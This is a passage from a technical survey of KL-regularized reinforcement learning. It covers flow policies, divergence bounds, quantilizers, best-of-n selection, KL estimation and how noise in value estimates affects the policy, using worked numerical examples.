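The advantage largely disappeared on five standard simulated manipulation tasks. DEFlow learned faster on four, but final success rates averaged 46.9% for DEFlow and 46.8% for soft actor-critic, and DEFlow took about three times as long to train. On one task, the solver's median error in the actor's gradient was 13.7%. A tighter solver cut the error to 2.8% without changing the finished policies' success rate, but errors during training may still have affected what the policies learned.

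Wang and colleagues avoid the repeated steps with a stochastic MeanFlow policy (SMFP), which draws two independent noise vectors. A network turns the first into an action in one pass, which lets the policy sample from separate peaks in the action distribution. The network also outputs a spread, and the policy uses the second vector to add Gaussian noise with that spread to the action. The average log of the spread gives a lower bound on the policy's entropy, up to a constant, so training can control randomness without computing the policy's density.

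The resulting policy is only loosely a maximum-entropy one. The entropy term takes effect only when the average log spread falls below a threshold. A threshold of −3, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.05, worked best in tests. When gathering data, the agent also draws several candidate actions and takes the one with the highest value. SMFP's results are therefore better evidence for using expressive actors than for sampling from exp(Q/τ).

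Over 20 runs, SMFP had the highest average return on six of seven simulated movement tasks. Some of the competing figures came from earlier publications rather than new runs. Ageev and colleagues ran all their own comparisons, three times per task, with critics of equal size. Five tasks appear in both papers:

| Task | SAC in SMFP's tests | DIME in SMFP's tests | SMFP | SAC in DEFlow's tests | DIME in DEFlow's tests | DEFlow |
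|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,997 | 2,568 | 3,826 | 2,510 | 2,485 | 3,318 |
| Walker2d | 4,988 | 6,448 | 6,777 | 4,517 | 4,866 | 4,973 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,617 | 13,464 | 15,769 | 14,190 | 13,476 | 12,534 |
| Ant | 5,531 | 7,104 | 7,518 | 5,995 | 5,975 | 5,673 |
| Humanoid | 5,160 | 11,814 | 10,246 | 5,042 | 4,981 | 4,211 |

DIME's return on Humanoid is more than twice as high in one paper as in the other, and the return of soft actor-critic (SAC) on HalfCheetah differs by a third. The critic and training set-up can evidently affect returns as much as how the actor draws actions. With matched critics, SAC had the highest total return over the five tasks, so a Gaussian policy remains a reasonable first choice unless the task needs several distinct actions in the same state.

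The base distribution can also be a diffusion model. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) start from a pretrained image generator and penalise divergence from it. They estimate the soft Q-value of a partly denoised image without training a separate value network, then adjust the generator along the gradient of that estimate. They report higher rewards on text-to-image tasks while preserving the variety of images.

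### Checking a sampler

A sampler should first run on a problem small enough to solve exactly. In 10,000 draws from the three-action example at τ = 1, the expected counts for actions 1, 2 and 3 are 4,481, 5,046 and 473, with standard errors of about 50, 50 and 21. A program that leaves out the base distribution would choose action 3 about 6,650 times, and one that resamples from only two candidates would choose it about 167 times. The test should include the lowest temperature the program will use, because candidate methods fail there. A text sampler can be tested with three tokens and a length of five, which give 243 texts, few enough to list. A continuous sampler can be tested against a fine grid over one action dimension.

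If the sampler's density is available, averaging its penalised score over many draws measures its total error, because the average falls short of the exact soft value by τ times the sampler's divergence from the Boltzmann policy. A shortfall of τ ln 2, about 0.69τ, would fit a sampler that has found only one of two equal peaks.

Missing peaks are harder to detect on a real task, where nobody knows how many there are. Testing the sampler on a problem with a known number of solutions, such as the four goals, shows whether it can represent several peaks. On the real task, one can score a large batch of actions drawn from the base distribution and look for high weights in regions the sampler never visits. One can also train the actor several times from different starting points and check whether the runs settle on different peaks, which would show that there is more than one.

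For methods that weight candidates, the usual check is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

It equals N when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single candidate has all the weight. A value near 1 means the choice depends mostly on one draw, so another batch could give a very different answer.

A high effective sample size can also be misleading. In the three-action example at τ = 0.1, most batches of 32 candidates don't include action 3. The weight is then spread over about nine copies of action 2, so the effective sample size is about nine, even though the Boltzmann policy would almost never choose action 2. When action 3 appears once, the effective sample size drops to 1. Repeating the test with ten times as many candidates reveals the problem, because the chosen actions change.

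## Bounding the distance from the base

A sampler that reproduces the Boltzmann policy perfectly can still take actions that are very unlikely under the base distribution. How far the policy can move from the base distribution depends on the temperature and on the span of the values, the difference between the largest and smallest action values in a state.

### Limits in a single state

An action's density ratio is exp((Q − V)/τ). The soft value V comes from averaging exp(Q/τ) under the base, so it can't lie outside the range of the values. Q − V is therefore between minus the span and the span, which gives

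exp(−span/τ) ≤ π(a)/π0(a) ≤ exp(span/τ)

The largest ratio divided by the smallest equals exp(span/τ), because V cancels. In the three-action example at τ = 1, the span is 2 and the ratios range from 0.64 to 4.73, so this quotient is 7.39. To keep every ratio below a number C, a designer can clip the values to a span of τ log C. For C = 10 and τ = 0.1, that span is 0.23.

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so it is at most span/τ. A second limit is tighter at high temperatures. Turning the Boltzmann formula around gives π0(a) = π(a) exp((V − Q(a))/τ). The base probabilities sum to one, so exp((V − Q)/τ) averages one over the policy's actions. Solving for V and substituting it into KL = (m − V)/τ, where m is the policy's expected value, gives

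KL(π‖π0) = log E[exp((m − Q(a))/τ)], with a drawn from π

The exponent averages zero and stays within an interval of width span/τ. For any such quantity, Hoeffding's lemma limits the right-hand side to an eighth of the squared width:

KL(π‖π0) ≤ span²/(8τ²)

The squared limit is the smaller of the two whenever the span is less than 8τ. In the three-action example:

| Temperature | span/τ | span²/(8τ²) | Actual KL (nats) |
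|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.153 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.689 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 50 | 4.591 |

At τ = 0.1 both limits are far too high, because the divergence in this example can't exceed 4.605 nats. At high temperatures the divergence is close to the variance of the values under the base distribution, divided by 2τ². The squared limit is then nearly exact if the base splits its probability evenly between the best and worst values.

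The same argument appears in differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can reveal about one person's data. The exponential mechanism used there also chooses outcomes with weights that grow exponentially with a score. *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition* (2019) proves that the mechanism's log ratios lie in an interval of limited width, and *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* (2019) applies Hoeffding's lemma to that interval.

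The Boltzmann policy also gets the most estimated value out of its divergence. Suppose another policy π has the same divergence D from the base as the Boltzmann policy π\*. By the identity that Schulman and colleagues used to prove π\* optimal, π has a penalised score of V − τ KL(π‖π\*), while π\* scores V. Both pay the same penalty τD, so the scores differ only through expected value:

E[Q] under π\* − E[Q] under π = τ KL(π‖π\*)

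The right side is never negative, so no policy with the same divergence has a higher expected value. A policy with a smaller divergence can't have a higher expected value either, because its penalised score would then exceed the maximum. Q here is the estimate, so a policy with a lower estimated value may actually be better.

### What closeness implies for a rare event

Suppose a designer wants to avoid a certain set of actions, to which the base gives a total probability q. Each action's probability grows by at most a factor of exp(span/τ), so the policy's probability P for the set satisfies

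P ≤ q exp(span/τ)

With values between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so an event with a base probability q of one in a million has a probability of at most 2.2%. At τ = 0.05 the factor is 485 million, and the limit exceeds 1, so it no longer constrains the probability. This happens whenever τ is below span/log(1/q), which is 0.072 here. The language model in the earlier example, whose base gave the correct answer once in a million attempts, started answering correctly at the same temperature. A rare mistake with a high estimated value gains probability just as a rare correct answer does.

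Another limit uses only the divergence and holds for every policy, Boltzmann or not. Sort the actions into two groups, those in the event and all the others. Ignoring differences within the groups can only lower the divergence, so

KL ≥ P log(P/q) + (1 − P) log((1 − P)/(1 − q))

The right side contains P log P + (1 − P) log(1 − P), which is minus the entropy of a two-way choice and so at least −log 2. It also contains −(1 − P) log(1 − q), which is never negative. Replacing the first by −log 2 and dropping the second leaves P log(1/q) − log 2, and therefore

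P ≤ (KL + log 2)/log(1/q)

This limit falls slowly as the event becomes rarer. With a divergence of 10 nats, it is 0.77 for a one-in-a-million event and still 0.39 for a one-in-a-trillion event. The density-ratio limit instead falls in proportion to q.

The formula is loose for small divergences because the log 2 term remains even when the divergence is zero. For a divergence of 0.01 nats and an event with a base probability of one in a million, it bounds the event's probability under the policy at 5.1%. Solving the two-group inequality numerically lowers the bound to 0.16%, which is still about 1,600 times the base probability. The Boltzmann policy reaches this bound at a suitable temperature if all the actions in the event share one value and all the others share a lower one.

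### Adding up the steps

A trajectory contains the agent's actions and the environment's responses. The environment responds with the same probabilities whether an action came from the policy or the base, so those probabilities cancel from the density ratio of the whole trajectory. What remains is the product of the ratios at each step, and its logarithm is a sum. Averaging over trajectories drawn from the policy gives the chain rule:

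KL(trajectory) = E[KL in s₁ + KL in s₂ + … + KL in s_T]

The states on the right are the ones the policy visits. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) limits this total over an agent's whole lifetime, for the sequence of observations that makes it largest.

A small divergence of 0.01 nats per step adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 steps. An event with a one-in-a-million probability under the base distribution can then have a probability of at most (10 + 0.693)/13.816, or about 0.77, under the policy. Solving the two-group inequality exactly gives 0.76, so the simple formula is almost as tight here.

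A random walk shows how this can happen without any unusual action. The base steps left or right with equal probability, and the policy steps right 57.1% of the time, a divergence of about 0.01 nats per step. Over 1,000 steps, the policy goes right at least 571 times in about half of its walks, while the base does so in about four walks in a million. No single step would look suspicious, because the base steps each way half the time. The policy ends up where the base rarely does because it slightly favors the same direction at every step, while the base's steps mostly cancel.

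The density-ratio limit is looser over many steps because the per-step limits multiply. A span of 0.283τ keeps every state's divergence at or below 0.01 nats and every ratio below 1.33, but over 1,000 steps the limit on the product of the ratios is about 10¹²³.

A policy that uses exact soft values satisfies a better limit on the total. Following the base for the whole episode incurs no penalty, so the best penalised score is at least the base's expected reward. Without discounting, this gives

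total KL ≤ (policy's expected reward − base's expected reward)/τ

If the reward for a whole episode lies between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.1, the total divergence is at most 10 nats, however many steps the episode has. The limit grows with the episode's length if the agent can earn up to 1 at every step. The argument fails for estimated values, because their errors can add divergence at every step without adding any reward.

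When a language model receives a single reward at the end of a response, choosing tokens with exact soft values is equivalent to drawing the whole response once from a Boltzmann policy. All the limits for one state then apply to the whole response, whatever its length, with the span of the reward replacing the span of the values.

### When the base is a copy

A base learned from demonstrations only approximates the person or program the designer trusts. Cohen and colleagues point out that a policy can be close to the copy without being close to the original. Suppose a trusted driver never runs a red light, but the copy does so with probability 0.005 because the demonstrations don't rule it out. The driver's divergence from the copy is 0.005 nats. A policy identical to the copy has zero divergence from the copy but infinite divergence from the driver.

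Cohen and colleagues prove a more troubling result for an idealised copy that uses Bayes' rule to weigh every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator, favouring those with short programs. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts reward-seeking behaviour. Both fit past data equally well, so the copy must give the second some weight, which depends on how much longer its program is.

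Once such an event occurs, a policy can obtain nearly the highest possible reward while keeping its divergence below roughly the length of that extra program. This limit does not depend on the amount of training data. More data only makes the remaining unprecedented events more complicated to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows extremely slowly. Real networks are not ideal Bayesian predictors, so the theorem shows a way the penalty can fail but not how often a trained model fails that way.

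### Quantilizers

The Boltzmann policy's largest density ratio depends on the values, so a designer who doesn't trust them may prefer a rule with a fixed cap. Jessica Taylor proposed one in 2015, the quantilizer. It ranks the actions by value and draws from the top fraction f of the base distribution, keeping the base's proportions within that fraction. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, spells out the rule for a finite list:

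1. Start with the most valuable action and give it probability π0(a)/f.
2. Continue down the ranking in the same way while the total stays below one.
3. Give the action that would take the total past one only the probability that is left.
4. Give all lower actions zero.

The ratio of a quantilizer's density to the base's never exceeds 1/f, so an event with base probability q has probability at most q/f under the quantilizer. The divergence from the base is at most log(1/f). *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, expresses the guarantee in terms of cost. For any nonnegative cost, a quantilizer with f = 0.1 has at most ten times the base's expected cost.

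No other policy with this guarantee has a higher expected value. A cost might apply to just one action, so the guarantee can hold for every cost only if no action's density ratio exceeds 1/f. The best policy under that cap assigns the most valuable action as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next most valuable, until the probabilities sum to 1.

The guarantee holds only if costs are never negative. Suppose half of the base's actions do 10 units of unmeasured good and the other half do 10 units of unmeasured harm. The base's average is zero, but if the measured values rank the harmful half on top, a quantilizer with f = 0.5 does 10 units of harm every time. Carey proves that when the unmeasured part of the reward has no upper or lower limit, only copying the demonstrations exactly gives any guarantee.

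Carey also tried quantilizers on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward instead of moving forward. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations, with five runs each. In all three tasks, they did better by the intended measure than agents trained to maximise the flawed reward. Compared with plain imitation, they did substantially better only on the hopping task with f = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task that met the theorem's condition. Nothing forced the networks to respect the cap, so the results are weak evidence about exact quantilizers.

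MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent draws from the better half of its actions at each of 20 steps, the cap for the sequence is 2²⁰, or about a million. Ranking complete sequences and drawing from the top half keeps the cap at 2, but the program must then generate and score complete sequences.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection draws n candidates from the base and keeps the one with the highest value. It is the zero-temperature limit of the earlier method that weights candidates by exp(Q/τ), and its density ratio to the base is likewise at most n. An event with probability q under the base has probability at most 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ after selection.

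If no two actions have the same value, the exact probability has a simple form, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive. Let F(a) be the base's probability of drawing an action no better than a, and F⁻(a) its probability of drawing a strictly worse one. The winner is no better than a exactly when all n candidates are, so

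π(a) = F(a)ⁿ − F⁻(a)ⁿ

In the three-action example, F is 0.70, 0.99 and 1. Best-of-10 chooses action 1 with probability 0.70¹⁰ = 0.028 and action 3 with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096. A quantilizer with f = 0.1 chooses action 3 with probability 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 and action 2 with probability 0.9. A Boltzmann policy at τ = 0.4 has nearly the same divergence from the base as best-of-10.

| Rule | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Largest density ratio | KL (nats) | Expected value |
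|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 1 | 0 | 1.310 |
| Boltzmann, τ = 0.4 | 0.122 | 0.618 | 0.260 | 26.0 | 1.10 | 2.137 |
| Quantilizer, f = 0.1 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 10 | 1.25 | 2.100 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.028 | 0.876 | 0.096 | 9.6 | 1.09 | 2.067 |

The Boltzmann policy has the highest expected value and a lower divergence than the quantilizer, but it makes the rarest action 26 times as likely. If action 3's estimate is wrong, the Boltzmann policy mistakenly chooses that action 26% of the time, compared with about 10% for the other two rules. Raising the estimate from 3 to 6 would increase the Boltzmann policy's probability of choosing action 3 to 99.8%. The other rules' probabilities would not change, because they use only the ranking of the estimates.

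The drawback of using only the ranking is that the quantilizer ignores how much the values differ. If the values were 1, 1.001 and 1.002, it would still drop action 1 entirely, although the choice would hardly matter. The Boltzmann policy would stay almost exactly at the base.

Many papers give the divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, but Beirami and colleagues show that this is only an upper bound. For n = 10, the formula gives 1.40 nats, while the true divergence in the example is 1.09. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence in the example can't exceed 4.605 nats. The formula is accurate when the candidates are almost certain to be different. If no response has a base probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. δ is usually small enough for long responses, but not for answers to yes-or-no questions.

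When the formula is accurate, best-of-n has nearly the highest win rate possible at its divergence from the base. The win rate is the chance that a policy's response outscores a fresh draw from the base, and *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives it as n/(n + 1) for best-of-n. This chance equals the expected percentile of the policy's response, so the policy with the highest win rate at the same divergence is the Boltzmann policy with percentiles as values. For n = 2, best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the Boltzmann policy wins 67.6%. At n = 10, the difference is under a tenth of a percentage point.

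The cap on the density ratio rises with n, so drawing more candidates weakens the protection. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n exploits an imperfect reward model's mistakes when n is large. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) gives a rule that draws N candidates and picks one at random from the top N/M, rounded up. With N = 300 and M = 10, it picks from the best 30. The density ratio never exceeds M, however large N becomes, and the result approaches a quantilizer with f = 1/M. Carey's quantilizers had to learn the top fraction from recorded demonstrations, but a language model can generate new candidates whenever the rule needs them.

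Sriraman and Block use the cap to bound the reward model's ranking errors. If the reward model misranks 1% of the pairs drawn from the base, it misranks at most 10% of pairs in which one response comes from a policy with a cap of 10. For best-of-100, the same argument gives only the trivial bound of 100%.

Some programs choose among candidates after every block of text rather than once at the end. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally reaches a similar balance of reward and divergence with a tenth as many candidates. But the limits accumulate over blocks. Choosing the best of 4 in each of 20 blocks allows a divergence of up to 12.7 nats and a density ratio of up to 4²⁰, or about a trillion.

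### Estimating the divergence from samples

A language model has too many possible responses to compute the divergence from its definition. Lambert gives the usual method:

1. Draw responses from the policy.
2. Compute the log-probability of every sampled token under the policy and under the base.
3. Subtract the base's log-probabilities from the policy's, add up the differences over each response, and average over responses.

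The responses must come from the policy, because drawing them from the base and reversing the subtraction would estimate KL(π0‖π) instead. Developers watch the estimate during training, since a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

The estimate is noisy, and for a single response it can be negative. In the three-action example at τ = 1, the true divergence is 0.153 nats, but the log ratio of one draw has a standard deviation of 0.58. Getting within 10% of the true value, to one standard error, takes about 1,400 draws. Lambert mentions less noisy estimators from a 2020 note by Schulman. One of them replaces each log ratio by

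u − 1 − log u, where u = π0(a)/π(a)

The added u − 1 averages zero under the policy, provided the policy gives some probability to every action the base can take. No term is negative. In the example, the standard deviation falls to 0.14, so the same precision takes about an eighteenth as many draws. The estimator can become unstable if the policy gives very little probability to an action that is common under the base, because that action rarely appears in the sample but has a very large u when it does.

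The chain rule provides another way to reduce noise. At each position in a sampled response, a program can compute the next-token divergence exactly by summing over the vocabulary, then add these divergences across positions. The only remaining randomness comes from sampling the responses.

Best-of-n needs a different method, because the program never computes the winner's probability under the selection rule. Beirami and colleagues use n and the winner's base probability to estimate the divergence. In the three-action example with n = 10, their estimator averages 1.12 nats, close to the true value of 1.09. They conjecture, but have not proved, that its average is never below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests are consistent with this.

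The density ratio of a single response under best-of-n can also be estimated. If ties are negligible, it is nFⁿ⁻¹, where F is the share of base responses that score lower. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) notes that the ratio can be estimated from base samples alone, though plugging an estimated F into the formula generally biases the result. Small errors in F matter when n is large. For n = 100, the ratio is 37 if F is 0.99 and 13.5 if F is 0.98.

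### What an average can hide

A policy could copy the base except that, one time in a thousand, it does something the base does once in a billion. That behaviour is a million times likelier than under the base, yet the divergence is only 0.013 nats. A sample of 500 responses from the policy has a 61% chance of not including it. The estimated divergence is then about −0.001 nats, so close to zero that the policy appears to match the base.

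Averaging over states can also hide a large divergence in one of them. If a policy matches the base in 999 of every 1,000 steps and diverges by 10 nats in the remaining one, its average divergence is 0.01 nats per step. In the state where it diverges, an action with a base probability of one in a million can have a probability of 76%. If the divergence were 0.01 nats in every state, the same action could have a probability of at most 0.16% in any state. The average is the same in both cases, so a program should also record the largest divergence in any state and the largest log ratio of any sampled action.

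A large ratio between new and old probabilities can be harmless when both are small. If a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100, but hardly any probability has moved. Lambert describes a 2026 training method, DPPO, that discards tokens according to an estimate of total variation, the amount of probability that has moved, because this is steadier than the ratios. This is sensible for keeping training stable, but Cohen and colleagues argue that total variation is a much worse measure than KL divergence for preventing rare disasters. A policy that does something once in a thousand attempts instead of once in a billion has moved only 0.1% of its probability.

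Ruling out rare behaviour by sampling takes many draws. If an event never occurs in N independent draws, its probability is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, so after 500 clean responses the rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean draws. A cap on the ratio of the policy's density to the base's limits the policy's rate without any draws from the policy, but the designer has to know the event's base probability. With a cap of 10, guaranteeing a rate below one in a million requires a base probability below one in ten million, and establishing this by sampling would take about 30 million clean draws from the base.

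## How noise in the value estimates reaches the policy

The limits on a policy's distance from the base hold even if its values are wrong, but the reward it earns depends on how accurate they are. A program can only estimate these values from finite samples of random rewards and next states, and a neural network adds further errors. Even if each action's error averages zero, choosing actions by their estimated values turns this noise into a systematic error.

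### The best of several noisy estimates

Suppose ten actions all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The largest of the ten estimates averages 1.54σ rather than zero. Ordinary Q-learning uses this maximum in its target for the previous state, so on average it overestimates that state's value. Economists call this effect the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimated the prize the most.

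The soft value with a uniform base has a smaller bias. It averages exp(Q/τ) over the actions and then takes the logarithm. For Gaussian noise, exp(noise/τ) has a mean of exp(σ²/(2τ²)). The mean of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the mean, so

bias of the soft value ≤ σ²/(2τ)

At τ = σ this is 0.5σ, about a third of the hard maximum's bias of 1.54σ. The soft value can't exceed the largest estimate, so its bias is also at most 1.54σ. The formula gives a smaller figure than that only when τ is above about 0.32σ.

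The bias builds up over many steps. If every reward is zero, every state offers ten such actions, and every backup adds fresh noise, the estimated value V of a state settles where V = γV + 1.54σ. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, V is about 31σ, although the true value is zero. The soft value at τ = σ would be too high by at most 10σ.

Overestimating every action in a state by the same amount does no direct harm, because the policy depends only on differences between action values. Fox and colleagues point out that noise does the most damage when the gap between two actions is about as large as the noise. The learner rarely confuses the actions if the gap is much larger, and loses little value by confusing them if it is much smaller. For two actions with independent noise σ, the expected loss from a greedy choice peaks at 0.24σ, when the gap is 1.06σ, and falls to about 0.05σ when the gap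 is 0.1σ or 3σ.

Bias that spreads between states can still make a clearly inferior action look best if that action leads to a region with badly inflated values. Exploring almost greedily partly corrects this, because the agent visits states with inflated values more often, which reduces the noise in their estimates.

### A temperature that removes the bias

If the value estimates are unbiased, the estimate for the next state's truly best action would be an unbiased target, but the learner doesn't know which action that is. Averaging the estimates over the base distribution gives a target that is too low on average, and taking their maximum gives one that is too high. As the temperature falls, the soft value rises continuously from the base average to the maximum, so Fox and colleagues could conclude that some temperature removes the bias.

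For example, if two actions have true values of 1 and 0, the base is uniform, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average over the base is 0.5 and the maximum averages 1.20. The soft value averages 1, the true maximum, at a temperature of about 0.35. Halving the noise lowers this temperature to about 0.04. If the two actions were equally good, every finite temperature would give an upward bias.

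The right temperature therefore depends on the noise and on the gap between the actions' values, but a learner that already knew which action was better and by how much would not need a temperature. The right temperature also varies between states and changes as data accumulate. This is why G-learning uses a simple schedule that lowers the temperature with the number of updates, at a rate chosen by trial and error.

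### The gridworld and the cliff

Fox and colleagues tested the schedule on an 8-by-8 grid with walls and a goal. At each step the agent could move to any of the eight neighbouring squares or stay where it was. It then slid to a random neighbouring square with a probability of up to 0.8. The experiment had three versions:

- Every step cost 1.
- The cost of a step was random, with mean 1 and standard deviation 2.
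- Each state and action had its own mean cost between 1 and 3, and the standard deviation was 4.

Each algorithm made 250,000 updates at states and actions drawn uniformly at random, so that differences in exploration couldn't affect the comparison. Over 100 runs, Fox and colleagues measured the average bias and average absolute error of the values, and the extra cost of acting greedily on them.

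In both versions with random costs, G-learning did better on all three measures than all the other algorithms, including Q-learning and Double Q-learning, which keeps two tables and uses one to choose an action and the other to score it. With fixed costs, the advantage was smaller. An algorithm that always averaged over the uniform base did better than Q-learning at first in every version, but later did worse because it was learning the value of acting at random.

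The schedules that worked best lowered the temperature more slowly when costs were noisier, which is consistent with the argument about bias. After 250,000 updates, the temperature had fallen to 0.004 with fixed costs, 0.04 with moderately noisy costs and 0.08 with the noisiest. However, G-learning had five preliminary runs on each problem to choose its rate, and the methods it was compared with had no comparable tuning. The comparison shows how well G-learning can work with a well-chosen schedule on a small table of values, but a user who can't do trial runs may gain less.

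The cliff experiment concerns randomness in the agent's own behaviour. The agent walks from the lower left corner of a grid to the lower right, with a cliff along the bottom row. Each step gives a reward of −1 and a fall gives −5. The agent returns to the start after it falls or reaches the goal. It takes a random action a tenth of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value.

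Q-learning learns values that assume it will make no random steps, so it takes the shortest path along the cliff edge and falls whenever a random step goes the wrong way. Expected SARSA learns the value of the policy it actually follows, including the random steps, so it learns to keep away from the edge. G-learning avoided the cliff even better than Expected SARSA because it penalises policies for moving away from the uniform base. Near the edge, a policy must rule out downward moves and so incurs a large penalty, while in open ground it can act almost at random with almost no penalty. The same penalty on precise behaviour made soft actor-critic avoid good but narrow manoeuvres, but here it happened to help. Its effect would fade as the temperature fell, but under the chosen schedule the temperature was still 4 after 250,000 updates.

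### Why the loss grows with the square of the error

Noise also changes the policy in the state where the agent is choosing. Let Q be the correct soft Q-values and Q̂ the estimates, and suppose that no estimate is off by more than ε. Dividing the Boltzmann policy π̂ built from the estimates by the correct one, π\*, cancels the base and leaves

π̂(a) ∝ π\*(a) exp((Q̂(a) − Q(a))/τ)

So π̂ is itself a Boltzmann policy, with π\* as its base and the value errors as its values. The errors lie between −ε and ε, which gives them a span of at most 2ε. The earlier limit of span²/(8τ²) on the divergence from any base then gives

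KL(π̂‖π\*) ≤ ε²/(2τ²)

A policy's penalised score falls short of the best possible by τ times its divergence from π\*, and therefore

lost penalised score ≤ ε²/(2τ)

With ε = 0.1 and τ = 1, the loss is at most 0.005. A greedy policy can lose up to 2ε = 0.2 in reward if the value estimate is ε too low for the best action and ε too high for another.

The comparison makes the Boltzmann policy look better than it should, because the two losses are measured under different objectives. In the three-action example at τ = 1, suppose the estimate for action 1, the worst action, is 0.1 too high and the estimates for the other two are 0.1 too low.

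| Policy built from | Expected value | KL from the base (nats) | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 1.599 | 0.153 | 1.446 |
| Wrong estimates | 1.545 | 0.104 | 1.441 |

The penalised score falls by 0.005, as the bound allows, but the expected value falls by 0.054. The errors happened to push the policy back towards the base, which reduced the penalty by 0.049 and offset most of the lost value. Small changes to the policy around π\* barely affect the penalised score, because π\* maximises it, but they change the expected value in proportion to the error, because π\* does not maximise the expected value.

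A guarantee for reward alone has to include what the penalty itself costs. If the best action has base probability p, the earlier limit on lost reward and the new one add up to

lost reward ≤ τ log(1/p) + ε²/(2τ)

The right side is smallest at τ = ε/√(2 log(1/p)), where it equals ε√(2 log(1/p)). With a uniform base, this is 2.15ε for ten actions, slightly worse than the greedy policy's 2ε, and 1.18ε for two actions, which is better. The loss is proportional to ε in both cases, and would be proportional to ε² only if the designer valued staying near the base.

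No other policy would let that designer improve much on the bound. Suppose two actions have equal base probabilities, and the data don't determine whether their values are ε and −ε or the reverse. For any policy, the expected values in the two cases cancel, so the two penalised scores add up to zero or less. The best possible score in each case is τ log cosh(ε/τ), so the loss averaged over the two cases is at least that much. This minimum is almost exactly ε²/(2τ) when the error is small relative to the temperature, and grows in proportion to ε when the error is much larger. Liu uses the same formula to prove lower bounds on how much data any learner needs.

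Over many steps, the penalised loss is τ times the discounted sum of the learned policy's divergences from π\* in the states it visits. If the soft Q-values are off by at most ε everywhere, the loss is at most ε²/(2τ(1−γ)). With ε = 0.1, τ = 1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.5, while a greedy policy with equally large errors in its own values could lose up to 20 in reward.

The worst case also overstates the effect of errors on actions the policy rarely takes. Liu shows that when the span of the errors is at most τ, the divergence is less than three quarters of their variance under π̂, divided by τ². An error on an action with a probability of 1% then has very little effect. Errors much larger than the temperature can make a rare action common, and the variance bound no longer applies.

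### How fast the loss falls with data

The average of N noisy measurements has an error proportional to 1/√N. The most a penalised policy can lose is proportional to the square of this error, so it shrinks as 1/N. Several recent results on how quickly such a policy can improve come from this rate. If each measurement has a standard deviation of 1, then 100 measurements per action leave a typical error of 0.1, and 10,000 leave 0.01. At τ = 1, a penalised policy can lose at most 0.005 with the first error and 0.00005 with the second, while a greedy policy can lose up to 0.2 and 0.02.

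Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to a learner that acts while it is still learning. Regret is the total shortfall from the best penalised score over T rounds. It grows like log T if the shortfall in round t shrinks like 1/t, and like 2√T if the shortfall shrinks like 1/√t, as in standard analyses. Going from ten thousand rounds to a million multiplies log T by 1.5 and √T by 10.

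Their bound for single-step problems is proportional to d log(NT)/τ, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. The eluder dimension d measures how often a learner that has fitted the earlier data can still mispredict new data. The proof assumes that the correct reward function is among the N candidates, that its values lie between 0 and 1, and that the noise averages zero and rarely takes extreme values. Unlike an earlier result with a similar rate, it doesn't assume that the base already covers the good actions. A second theorem gives a logarithmic bound for problems with several steps, with an extra factor of the number of steps squared.

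The algorithm adds a bonus to uncertain value estimates, so it overestimates them by design. The bonus leads the learner to try those actions, and their estimates then improve. Fox and colleagues saw a similar self-correction in greedy exploration, where the overestimation was unintended.

The bound contains 1/τ, so it weakens as the temperature falls. Ignoring constants, log(T)/τ is smaller than √T over a million rounds only if τ is above about 0.014. Zhao and colleagues motivate their work by observing that developers improve large language models using only tens of thousands of samples. Their theorem may partly explain this, but a pretrained model also starts with most of the knowledge it needs, and the logarithmic bound applies to the penalised score, not to reward.

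The learner that Liu studies draws N next states from its simulator for every state and action, estimates the transition probabilities and solves the estimated problem exactly. With H = 1/(1−γ) as the effective number of steps, the penalised loss from any starting state is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

min{√(H³/N), H³/(τN)}

The Q-values have errors of about √(H³/N). The loss is proportional to these errors while they exceed the temperature, and to their square once they fall below it. For γ = 0.99 and τ = 1, the change comes at around a million samples per state and action if constants are ignored. Liu also proves that, over a wide range of accuracies, no algorithm can do fundamentally better, even if it chooses where to sample as it goes. For sample sizes from 100 to 30 million, the loss stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the formula in simulations of a difficult problem with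 H = 40 and a single choice between two actions.

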